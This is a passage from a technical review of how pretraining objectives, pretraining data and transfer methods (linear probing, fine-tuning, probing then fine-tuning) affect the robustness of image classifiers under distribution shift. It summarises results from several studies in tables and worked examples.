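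The proof assumes that no linear classifier separates the training classes perfectly and that training runs to convergence. Large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, and fine-tuning usually stops early, so these assumptions may not hold in practice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found some evidence that stopping early matters. When they fine-tuned CLIP with a low learning rate or for few epochs, it kept some robustness to a bias in the new data, but its accuracy was generally lower.

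They also tested the idea on ImageNet, comparing 55 networks pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet against a baseline of 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch. On ImageNet-V2, none exceeded 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images. Sketches look unlike anything in ImageNet, whereas ImageNet-V2 contains the same kind of photographs as ImageNet.

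Four artificial shifts gave a cleaner test. Two changed the test images in a way not seen in training, by tinting them or turning them upside down. The other two changed only proportions. In one, half of the training images had a tint that matched their class, but the test tints were random. In the other, common and rare classes swapped frequencies. Pretrained transformers had substantial effective robustness to the new tint and the flip, but almost none to the changed proportions.

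Fixing a bias therefore requires changing the fine-tuning. On FMoW, where the test images come from later years and some regions have few training images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined a pretrained network with a method that retrains the last layer on data balanced by region. Pretraining and retraining each added some effective robustness, and together they added more. They corrected mostly different images.

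A small unbiased dataset can also work better than a large biased one. In a set of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but 2% of the men are blond. A pretrained network fine-tuned on the whole set did little better than the baseline trend on the worst-scoring group. Fine-tuning on 64 images of women, half of them copies with edited hair colour, produced a model that was accurate and robust.

Pretraining does not guarantee good extrapolation either. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that even a mild shift could hurt CLIP models more than models trained from scratch if that kind of shift was rare in the pretraining data.

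### Why objectives differ on Waterbirds

Cohen-Wang and colleagues do not compare objectives, since their 55 pretrained networks vary in architecture, data and objective at once. Their argument still implies where the objective can matter, because the objective affects fine-tuning only through the starting weights. New hospitals, cameras and drawing styles all require extrapolation, so differences between objectives are unsurprising on Camelyon17, iWildCam and DomainNet. Waterbirds fits this argument less well. Its training set contains all four pairings of bird and background, so the problem is bias, yet the ImageNet-1k transformers differ by 8.4 points and pretraining on ImageNet-21k adds 12.2.

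The rarity of the unusual pairings explains at least part of this. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images (5%) show a bird on the "wrong" background. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found one exception to their rule in the tint experiment. When 90% of the training images had the tint of their class, pretrained models gained some effective robustness, perhaps because they generalised better from the few counterexamples. Waterbirds has half the proportion of counterexamples that this experiment had.

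Liu and colleagues also trained on batches with equal numbers from each group. With their batch size and schedule, each of the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land appears roughly 4,000 times during training. Balanced batches remove most of the benefit of relying on the background, but the network still has to learn what a waterbird on land looks like from 56 photographs, which is more a problem of extrapolation than of bias.

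The supervised transformer has the highest average accuracy of the three on Waterbirds when each pairing is weighted by how common it is in training, at 94.7%, compared with 92.8% for MAE and 90.1% for MoCo. The order is reversed for worst-group accuracy, so part of MoCo's lead on the rare pairings may come from giving up accuracy on the common ones.

The ranking of the models also depends on the fine-tuning method. MoCo's 8.4-point lead over the supervised model falls to 4.0 points with Mixup and to less than two with GroupMix and CORAL. With GroupDRO, which targets the worst group, MoCo scores 86.7%, MAE 87.4% and the supervised model 87.0%, all within one standard deviation of each other. The ImageNet-21k transformer still reaches 92.6%. On this dataset, a fine-tuning method designed to counter bias removes the differences between objectives but not the benefit of the larger labelled dataset.

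## How the transfer step changes the ranking

Whether the backbone is frozen or trained during transfer can reverse the ranking of the objectives. A linear probe uses the pretrained features unchanged, whereas fine-tuning can change them substantially. Masked models tend to score poorly with a linear probe but well after fine-tuning.

### Between a probe and full fine-tuning

Kaiming He and colleagues also tested settings between linear probing and full fine-tuning. They froze most of an MAE ViT-L and trained only its last layers and the classifier on ordinary ImageNet.

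| Layers trained besides the classifier | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5% |
| Half of the last layer | 79.1% |
| The last layer | 81.0% |
| All 24 (full fine-tuning) | 84.9% |

The trained half of the last layer is a small network that processes each patch's vector separately, without attention. Training it amounts to putting a nonlinear classifier on top of frozen features, and this alone closes about half the gap to full fine-tuning. Much of the information was therefore already in the features, in a form that a linear classifier could not use. For example, suppose two features are each +1 or −1, and an image shows a cat when they have the same sign. No weighted sum of the features separates cats from other images, but a classifier that can multiply them gets every image right, because the product is +1 for cats and −1 for everything else.

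MoCo v3's ViT-L beats MAE's under a linear probe but loses to it once some of the layers are trained, trailing by 2.6 points when four are. Both networks have the same design and learned from the same images, so which objective looks better depends only on the transfer step. He and colleagues measured these accuracies on clean photographs and did not test the partly tuned networks under shift.

Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, doubt that the objective is the main cause of such reversals. They compared 26 models pretrained on ImageNet-1k without labels, each with either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 backbone. The backbone explained more of the relative differences between probing and fine-tuning than the type of objective did. The backbone cannot explain He and colleagues' result, because both of their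 networks were ViT-Ls. But Marks and colleagues also found that normalising the frozen features before probing helped some models a great deal, especially masked ones, so part of MAE's weakness under a probe may be due to how its features are scaled.

In the same study, a model's rank under an ImageNet linear probe was the best predictor of its rank on eleven other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. This supports using probes to choose a backbone for a new task. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the evaluation used labelled images from each of the eleven datasets, whereas a classifier in use must handle a shift it was not trained for.

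### Thirty-seven emeralds

Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a practical task, though with very little data. In *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, they graded the clarity of emeralds from 37 photographs, split 21, nine and seven across three classes. They froze four ViT-B/16 backbones, including SigLIP2, a contrastive model that matches images with captions. They then trained several classifiers on the features, each time holding out one stone for testing. As a control, they replaced the features with random numbers. The table gives the area under the ROC curve in per cent, averaged over the classes.

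| Classifier | Supervised | SigLIP2 | MAE | DINOv3 | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 76.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 47.4 |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 73.9 | 69.7 | 55.1 | 53.0 | 43.4 |
| Random forest (nonlinear) | 71.3 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 40.3 |
| XGBoost (nonlinear) | 60.4 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 68.9 |

MAE trails the supervised and caption-trained backbones by about ten points or more under the linear classifiers, and catches up with SigLIP2 only under the nonlinear ones. Its best result is very weak evidence, because the same classifier scored 68.9 on random numbers. The random forest result is more believable, but the supervised backbone still beats MAE by 11 points there.

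Hackett and colleagues also edited photographs of the 21 clear stones to add dark deposits, which should change the grade. The linear classifier's grade changed for eight stones with SigLIP2, four with the supervised backbone, one with DINOv3 and none with MAE. Only the supervised and MAE backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, so comparing them with SigLIP2 and DINOv3 can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

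### How fine-tuning can damage good features

If fine-tuning can use information that a probe misses, it might seem the better choice everywhere. Under a large shift it can be much worse. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain why with a network of two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into k features, and a vector v, the head, turns the features into a prediction:

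f(x) = v·(Bx)

Pretraining supplies B. A linear probe trains only v, and fine-tuning trains both. The argument then runs as follows:

1. As in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' proof, training changes B only along directions that occur in the training data. Along any other direction, B keeps its pretrained values.
2. The head usually starts at zero or at random, so it has far to go. While it learns, B changes as well, and the head ends up suited to the changed features.
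3. Inputs from a new domain also vary along directions that the training data lack. Their features are partly the old ones, which no longer match the head.

Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training image. If pretraining has already produced the feature x₁ + x₂, the head only needs to multiply it by 2. A linear probe learns to do this from the training images, and its output is then correct even for images where x₂ is not zero.

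Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and can also change b, the feature's weight on x₁, which starts at 1. Fitting the training images requires v × b = 2. With very small gradient steps, b² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, so training ends at b ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1. The network therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is wrong when x₂ is nonzero.

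In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' single-layer classifier, the pretrained weight carries over to the new domain. When a second layer is added on top, the weight still carries over, but its output goes to a head that has adapted to something else.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the error on shifted inputs has a lower bound throughout fine-tuning:

√L_shift ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

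L_shift is the mean squared error under shift, and w\* is the ideal overall weight vector. The number σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. The angle θ compares the directions that the pretrained features use with those missing from the training data. The last two quantities matter most for practice:

- φ measures how far the initial head is from the ideal one. If it is zero, the bound disappears, which suggests starting from a better head.
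- ε is the error of the pretrained features. If it is large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem has no force. Fine-tuning does predictable harm only when there are good features to damage.

The lower bound on fine-tuning's error under shift holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove it. A probe's error under shift, by contrast, approaches zero as the features approach the ideal ones. On ordinary test data, fine-tuning does better than a probe when the features are slightly wrong, because it can correct them.

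### Probing first, then fine-tuning

The remedy that follows from φ is to train a linear probe first, then use its weights as the head and fine-tune the whole network. In the invented example, training the probe already gives v = 2, so the training error and the gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this procedure keeps the error under shift at zero when the features are perfect. They have no such proof for imperfect features, the case that matters in practice, so the evidence there is experimental.

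They tested ten shifts. The table gives shifted accuracy in per cent.

| Training data → test data | Fine-tuning | Linear probe | Probe, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a close reproduction of it | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL, a different photo collection | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Animals → other kinds of the same animals | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| 30 broad categories → other members of them | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
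| DomainNet sketches → other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Satellite images, North America → Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet → V2, R, Sketch and A (mean) | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| Mean of all ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On ordinary test data, fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy, the probe 82.9% and the combination 85.7%. But the probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. As the theory predicts, the exceptions were the two test sets most like their training data, the reproduced CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-V2.

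DomainNet inflates the average gap. Fine-tuning did worse than the probe there even on ordinary test images (84.5% against 89.4%), which looks like plain overfitting, since the training set has only about 20,000 images. Without DomainNet, the probe's average lead under shift shrinks from 6.9 points to 5.0.

Two further checks give mixed support to the explanation. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate on the shifted data itself, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%, so early stopping did not close the gap. During fine-tuning on the animal dataset, features of familiar animals moved by 0.0188 and those of the new kinds by 0.0167. This difference is in the expected direction but small. In the linear theory, features along unfamiliar directions do not move at all, so real networks match it only loosely. Training the probe before fine-tuning reduced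 both movements nearly twentyfold.

### Which objectives this applies to

The backbones in these main experiments were all contrastive. The ImageNet tests used a ViT-B/16 pretrained with CLIP, and the others used ResNet-50s pretrained with CLIP or versions of MoCo. The results therefore do not show how much a supervised or masked backbone loses when fine-tuned.

The theory suggests that masked models should behave differently, since linear classifiers perform poorly on their frozen features. Kumar and colleagues tested a weaker contrastive backbone, a MoCo checkpoint with 10% lower ImageNet accuracy, on the animal dataset. With that backbone, fine-tuning beat linear probing under shift, 71% to 66%.

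MAE also seems to do better on ImageNet-R with fine-tuning than with a linear probe. Kong and colleagues' linear probe of a ViT-B reached 25.2%, while He and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B reached 48.3%. These figures come from different studies, but differences in pretraining probably can't explain a 23-point gap. For CLIP, fine-tuning lowered ImageNet-R accuracy from 70.6% to 52.4%. Freezing the backbone for robustness would therefore help CLIP but badly hurt MAE.

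Another remedy, from Wortsman and colleagues, is to average the weights of the fine-tuned network with those of a zero-shot classifier, which works without any training on the new task. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that this raised mean accuracy over five shifts from 68.6% to 77.4%, and clean ImageNet accuracy from 86.2% to 87.1%. The method does not apply directly to MAE or DINO, because neither can classify images without a classifier trained on its features.

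### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, tested networks after every epoch. Most were ResNets pretrained on labelled images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what the trend for standard models predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. In the pretrained networks, it rose to a peak partway through fine-tuning and then faded. Networks trained from scratch never showed significant effective robustness.

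By the end of fine-tuning, the network's effective robustness had disappeared on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Shifted accuracy kept rising, but by less than the standard line predicts from the gain in clean accuracy, so effective robustness fell. Stopping fine-tuning when effective robustness peaked would therefore produce a model with higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on both clean and shifted data.

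Forgetting what was learned in pretraining does not seem to explain why a network loses effective robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Reusing the pretrained classifier's own classes or changing the order of easy and hard examples did not prevent the loss either.

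Freezing the backbone does not fully protect robustness. In one comparison, CLIP had high effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 as a zero-shot classifier but none with a linear probe. The probe leaves every feature unchanged, so the loss can come entirely from the classifier on top. This fits with Kumar and colleagues' results, in which linear probing did worse than fine-tuning when tested on ImageNet-V2.

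The study included no MAE or DINO backbones, so it is not known whether they follow the same curve. Even so, any comparison between objectives after a fixed number of epochs may measure the backbones at different points on their curves, because one may adapt to the new task faster than another.

### Is it the backbone or the classifier?

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, devised a way to tell whether poor performance on shifted data comes from the backbone or the linear head. They train the backbone on the original data and freeze it, then train one linear head on the original data and another on a small amount of labelled data from the shifted domain. If only the second head does well on shifted images, the backbone had the necessary information and the first head failed to use it. If both do badly, the problem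 is in the backbone.

Write A_orig for accuracy on original test data with the ordinary head, A_shift for accuracy on shifted data with that same head, and A_new for accuracy on shifted data with the retrained head. The drop in accuracy then splits into two parts:

A_orig − A_shift = (A_new − A_shift) + (A_orig − A_new)

The first part is the head's share. Shi and colleagues call the second the shift sensitivity and attribute it to the backbone.

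One study compared a supervised network with three methods that match views (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four autoencoders. The autoencoders compress and reconstruct whole images without hiding patches, so the results are at best indirect evidence about MAE.

Two of the datasets are artificial. In the first, each picture joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. During training, every 0 comes with a car and every 1 with a plane, so a network can ignore the photograph. At test time the pairing is random, and the network has to recognise the photograph. In the second, the colour of a simple shape perfectly predicts its form during training but not at test time. The other datasets are Camelyon17 and FMoW. Shi and colleagues also made versions of these with training images chosen so that the hospital or region was perfectly correlated with the label.

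The table gives each family's average accuracy on shifted data, in per cent, first with the ordinary head and then with the retrained one. FMoW scores are for the worst region.

| Test | Supervised | View-matching | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph next to a digit | 50.7 → 51.5 | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.6 → 79.9 |
| Form of a coloured shape | 33.3 → 44.0 | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.4 → 52.5 |
| Camelyon17 | 79.4 → 86.8 | 81.0 → 89.8 | 55.2 → 86.9 |
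| Camelyon17, perfect correlation | 67.5 → 73.4 | 76.8 → 80.9 | 65.1 → 83.1 |
| FMoW | 28.7 → 35.6 | 22.3 → 29.6 | 15.5 → 22.8 |
| FMoW, perfect correlation | 20.4 → 25.7 | 19.7 → 26.9 | 14.9 → 18.3 |

The three families' scores differ only after the head is retrained. With the ordinary head, all three are at chance on both artificial datasets (50% and 33%). Retraining it shows that the supervised network had learned almost nothing about the photographs, while the label-free ones had learned a good deal. This is expected, because once the digit determines the label, recognising the car does not help lower the cross-entropy, whereas an autoencoder still has to reconstruct the car.

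Results on the real datasets favour label-free training less consistently. On Camelyon17 with perfect correlation, the autoencoders move from last to first when the head is retrained. On FMoW, the supervised network leads by six points with either head, and the view-matching methods match it only when the correlation is perfect. The advantage of label-free training also depends on how extreme the shortcut is. On the coloured shapes, the supervised network scores perfectly after retraining whenever colour and form are not perfectly correlated.

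Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised models are more sensitive to shift, citing a drop in accuracy of 37.7 points on FMoW, compared with 9.1 for the view-matching methods and 5.0 for the autoencoders. Those drops mostly reflect how accurate the networks were on the original data, because a less accurate network has fewer points to lose. Adding each drop back to the shifted accuracy gives an original accuracy of about 73% for the supervised network, 39% for the view-matching methods and 28% for the autoencoders.

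Results also vary widely within a family. On Camelyon17 with perfect correlation, SimCLR reached 85.8% and BYOL 74.8%, a wider gap than that between the view-matching average and the supervised network. The backbones learned only from each task's own training images, so the experiments test the losses without a general pretraining stage. Retraining the head requires labels from the new domain, which a hospital may not have. It is a way to diagnose the model, and the resulting scores do not predict accuracy in use.

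### Copying only the attention

Fine-tuning transfers all of a pretrained network's weights. In 2024, Li, Tian and colleagues tested whether a masked model's attention patterns alone were enough. They trained new networks from random weights to solve the task while copying, layer by layer, which patches the pretrained network attends to. According to Ponnock, these networks recovered most of the clean accuracy of fine-tuning but were measurably less accurate under shift. Li's group suspected that the missing robustness came from the pretrained features, since the new networks had to learn their own.

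Ponnock repeated the experiment on a smaller scale, with an MAE ViT-S teacher and 100 ImageNet classes. The copying worked almost perfectly. The fine-tuned networks started from the teacher's weights, but their attention patterns ended up diverging from the teacher's 97 times as much as those of the copying networks.

The table shows the three runs. The robustness score is the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy, averaged over ImageNet-A, R, Sketch and V2. The gap is the fine-tuning score minus the attention-copying score.

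| Run | Epoch at which early stopping ended it | Clean accuracy, stopped → full 300 epochs | Robustness gap, stopped → full 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 82.5% → 88.5% | 0.058 → 0.004 |
| 2 | 220 | 86.1% → 87.9% | 0.032 → 0.001 |
| 3 | 290 | 88.0% → 88.3% | 0.018 → 0.011 |

The gap was larger in runs that stopped earlier, and finishing the schedule nearly closed it. In the first run, the attention patterns settled by epoch 24 and clean accuracy reached 93% of its final value by epoch 119, but the robustness score did not peak until epoch 294.

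In the completed runs, networks trained from scratch had a mean score of 0.419, compared with 0.489 for attention copying and 0.494 for fine-tuning. On this measure, the attention patterns alone provided over nine tenths of the benefit of masked pretraining. Part of that benefit comes from higher clean accuracy, since the score rises with it.

The gap remained on ImageNet-C, where the fully trained copying networks scored between 0.707 and 0.712, compared with 0.755 for the one fine-tuned network tested and 0.722 for the one trained from scratch. A network that copies a masked model's attention may therefore be weaker on corruptions even after full training, but this could be chance, since each comparison group had only one network.

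Ponnock's ratio rises with training while Andreassen and colleagues' residual falls, mostly because the two measures differ. On either measure, training for longer can reverse the result of a comparison made at one fixed training length. This strengthens the suspicion that MAE's poor result on iWildCam is partly due to the 12-epoch schedule.

### What a comparison should report

A study that ranks pretraining objectives by robustness should give readers enough to tell a difference in the backbone from a difference in the transfer step. At a minimum, that means:

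- Clean and shifted accuracy for a linear probe on normalised features, for fine-tuning of the last few layers, for full fine-tuning, and for probing followed by fine-tuning.
- Results at several points in training, with every schedule run to its end, so that readers can compare backbones at equal clean accuracy as well as at equal cost.
- A separate search for the learning rate of each backbone, using only in-distribution data, and the spread over several random seeds.
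- Where the training data may contain a shortcut, shifted accuracy with an ordinary head and with one retrained on shifted data, along with the number of shifted labels used.
- The definition of effective robustness and the baseline models behind it.

None of the studies in this section does all of this for supervised, contrastive and masked backbones pretrained on the same images. The easiest useful addition would be to try probing followed by fine-tuning on all three. If Kumar and colleagues' account is right, this should help most where the frozen features already work well under shift, and least for MAE.

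## The amount and diversity of pretraining data

Developers often start from backbones pretrained on far more images than ImageNet-1k contains. CLIP, for example, was pretrained on 400 million captioned images. According to Fang and colleagues, its accuracy falls by about six points between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, compared with about twelve for ordinary ImageNet models. CLIP differs from those models in its loss, its images and its use of text, and any of the three could explain its smaller drop. The cause matters to developers because they should look for better objectives if it is the loss, but focus on collecting data if it is the images.

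### Labels and captions for the same photographs

CLIP uses a contrastive loss like SimCLR's, but it matches each image with its caption instead of with another view of the image. The other captions in the batch serve as negatives. To classify an image, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector.

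Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used in testing, and the contrastive loss. Miller and colleagues had already found that models trained on a fraction of the data stay on the same line, which counted against the number of images as the explanation.

To test the captions, the team recovered the Flickr text of ImageNet's photographs. Of the 14.2 million web addresses in the full collection, they kept the 642,147 that were for Flickr photographs in the 1,000 standard classes. They then removed images outside the ImageNet-1k training set and those with profane text, which left 463,622. Each caption combines the photograph's original title (such as "A Phone Call at Night" for a picture of a payphone), tags and description, and 94% of the captions contain the name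 of the class.

They then trained CLIP's version of ResNet-50 on the captions, and trained the same image encoder with a linear classifier on the labels. When both were trained on all the images, the label-trained network had far higher clean accuracy, so a fair comparison needs label-trained networks that were trained on fewer images. All figures are percentages.

| Training signal | Share of images used | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
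|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 30 | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions | 100 | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels | 40 | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels | 100 | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Class name as caption | 100 | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

Linear interpolation between the 30% and 40% rows gives the expected scores of a label-trained network with 31.5% clean accuracy. The caption-trained network scores 1.0 to 1.4 points below those values on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and 2.2 points above on ObjectNet. Training on captions instead of labels therefore does not consistently improve robustness when the photographs are the same.

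The last row tests the loss more directly. Its captions are fixed sentences containing only the class name, so they carry the same information as the labels. The network trained on these captions has slightly higher clean accuracy than the label-trained one but scores 4.2 points lower on ImageNet-R and 3.3 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's loss, if it has any effect here, therefore lowers accuracy on renditions.

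Fang and colleagues attribute the differences between such networks solely to the loss, which is a little too strong, because the caption-trained networks also used a different optimiser, larger batches and 32 epochs instead of 90. A dataset of this size may also be too small for learning language. To check this, they started from OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Clean accuracy rose to as much as 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

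### When worse predictions look more robust

The sentences used in testing did not matter either. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of sentence templates and class names on a trained CLIP model. Some raised its effective robustness, but only by making it less accurate, and mixing random guesses into its predictions had the same effect.

Random guesses can make a model look more robust. Suppose a model scores 60% on ImageNet and 50% on ImageNet-V2. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 46.4% on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 60% clean accuracy, so this model's effective robustness is 3.6 points. Replacing half of the model's answers with random guesses lowers its scores to about 30% and 25%. The line predicts only 13.1% for a model with 30% clean accuracy, so effective robustness rises to 11.9 points even though the model has become worse on both test sets.

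### Different images with similar losses

If neither the text nor the loss explains CLIP's robustness, changing the images should make a difference. Fang and colleagues tested this with YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. They compared CLIP with a method that makes almost no use of language:

1. They took a ViT-B/16 that had been through SimCLR pretraining on the YFCC images alone.
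2. They searched each title and description for the names of ImageNet classes. If exactly one class appeared, it became the image's label. This produced 1,694,125 labelled images, 11% of the collection.
3. They fine-tuned the network on these images for one epoch, with the classes balanced.

The table compares the two methods with networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the estimated shifted accuracy of a label-trained network with the same clean accuracy, interpolated from the ImageNet-Captions experiments. All figures are percentages.

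| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average shifted accuracy | Estimate for ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 | 15.4 |
| SimCLR, then labels from text matching | 35.7 | 18.8 | 14.3 |

Both methods score about 4.5 points above the estimate. Changing the pretraining images raised effective robustness, while replacing CLIP's loss with SimCLR and a classifier made no visible difference. The estimate is rough because the ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s and the averages may not cover exactly the same test sets.

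SimCLRv2 (a later version of SimCLR), SimSiam and SwAV all learn by matching views, although they avoid collapse in different ways. When pretrained on ImageNet, they had little or no effective robustness on average over ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. A view-matching loss on ImageNet is therefore not enough to produce CLIP's robustness, while two rather different methods both gain robustness from YFCC. Fang and colleagues therefore credit the robustness to the distribution of the images.

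The conclusion is convincing for CLIP, but the loss may still have some effect, because both YFCC networks used a contrastive loss at some stage. Training on the text-matched labels from scratch gave at most 5.7% accuracy, too low for a useful comparison, so it is unknown whether a purely supervised network would gain as much from these images. The experiment also does not show what makes YFCC better. ImageNet's photographs come largely from Flickr too, but its annotators selected them to fit a class and excluded drawings. YFCC may contain more drawings and unusual views.

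Masked models are a partial exception. Fang and colleagues found that MAE had more effective robustness than the view-matching methods, though far less than CLIP, but they did not identify the cause. Model size may be part of the reason, since MAE beat supervised training on renditions only in the larger of the networks that He and colleagues tested.

### What a pretraining set needs

"Diversity" can mean more classes, more variety within a class or more kinds of picture. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) changed these properties one at a time in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*. They pretrained convolutional networks with labels, fine-tuned them on iWildCam and compared their scores on familiar and new cameras. They chose iWildCam because Miller and colleagues had found that, when scores on new cameras are plotted against scores on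 familiar ones, pretrained networks follow a higher line than networks trained from scratch. Each change in the pretraining data could therefore raise or lower the line.

| Change to the pretraining data | Effective robustness on new cameras |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images instead of 150,000 | Lower, but clearly better than training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
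| 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| Classes merged further, into 85 or 37 | No further loss |
| Classes merged into 17 | Lower again |
| Classes merged into 5 | Still better than training from scratch |
| Only animals, or only objects | The same for both |
| Four times the classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No change |
| 4 subclasses in each broad class instead of 12 | No change |
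| iNaturalist instead of ImageNet | No change |
| Images from Stable Diffusion, 150,000 in total | No change |
| Images from Stable Diffusion, 1.2 million in total | Slightly lower than with real photographs |
| Computer-generated fractal patterns | Much lower, but better than training from scratch |

The result for animals and objects is surprising, because iWildCam contains only animals. Pretraining on animals gave slightly higher scores, but the networks pretrained on objects did at least as well on new cameras as expected from their scores on familiar ones. Animals in the background of object photographs are unlikely to explain this, because only 1.1% of images in a sample of ImageNet images with several labels each showed both an animal and an object class.

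Merging the classes directly tests the supervised objective because it changes the labels but not the images. Finer labels modestly improved robustness, and pretraining with only five classes kept part of the benefit.

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the number of images matters most. Fang and colleagues ruled out dataset size, but the two studies cover different ranges. Ramanujan and colleagues saw large effects between 5,000 and about a million images. They also fine-tuned CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million pairs, which fell on the same iWildCam line as ImageNet networks. When they pretrained new CLIP models on 10, 50 and 100 million pairs and tested them without fine-tuning, the line hardly moved on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch. Extra images seem to raise effective robustness up to a point and then mostly raise accuracy.

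The CLIP models were trained with a different loss and on up to 300 times as many images as ImageNet-1k contains, but neither difference produced additional effective robustness on new cameras. MAE's effective robustness on iWildCam was also zero in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On this dataset, the objective may change how well a model learns the task, but there is little sign that it changes how much the model's performance drops on images from a new camera.

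These rules may not hold for other shifts. Ramanujan and colleagues repeated some of the tests on DomainNet, training on one style and testing on another. For most pairs of styles, pretraining on ImageNet did not raise the line. The clearest exception was training on infographics and testing on sketches. For that pair, merging ImageNet's classes into 232 removed all the benefit of pretraining, although the same change had hardly mattered for camera traps. Subsets of 25,000 to 150,000 images all gave about the same benefit, well below that of the full dataset.

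### Several losses on one large collection

The experiments so far mostly compare forms of supervision or datasets. Mishra, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple, Efficient and Scalable Contrastive Masked Autoencoder for Learning Visual Representations*, compared contrastive and masked losses on JFT-300M. They also introduced CAN, which combines the two. CAN makes two views of each image, hides half the patches in each and adds noise to the rest. It then minimises

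L = λ₁ L_contrastive + λ₂ L_reconstruction + λ₃ L_noise

The first two losses work as in SimCLR and MAE, and the third trains the network to predict the noise in the visible patches. The three loss weights add up to one. The best value for the contrastive weight, λ₁, was 0.03, because the contrastive loss has much larger values than the other two.

The table shows clean ImageNet accuracy in per cent for a ViT-L. Pretraining lasted 800 epochs on ImageNet and the equivalent of 5,000 ImageNet epochs on JFT-300M, or about 21 passes through the larger dataset.

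| Method | ImageNet, linear probe | JFT-300M, linear probe | ImageNet, fine-tuned | JFT-300M, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 73.9 | 73.4 | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| MAE | 71.4 | 64.1 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| CAN | 76.2 | 75.4 | 84.7 | 86.1 |

After fine-tuning, all three methods gain from the larger collection, and SimCLR and MAE score almost the same. Under a linear probe, none of them gains, and MAE drops seven points. MAE's long run on JFT-300M was unstable until Mishra and colleagues lowered the learning rate, so optimisation could explain part of the drop. Frozen features from ImageNet pretraining also have an advantage on a test set of ImageNet photographs.

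Mishra and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned networks on shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. CAN beat SimCLR and MAE in nearly all cases, whether pretraining used JFT-300M or ImageNet. This makes the combined loss a good choice for accuracy under shift at either scale. It is less clear whether the loss adds effective robustness, because CAN is also 0.6 points more accurate than SimCLR on clean images after JFT-300M pretraining. Taori and colleagues found that one extra point of clean accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so that lead could add about five points there.

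The loss may determine whether more data helps at all. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) trained SimCLR and CLIP on the same subsets of Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned web images. The table shows the pretrained networks' accuracy (%) after transfer to new tasks.

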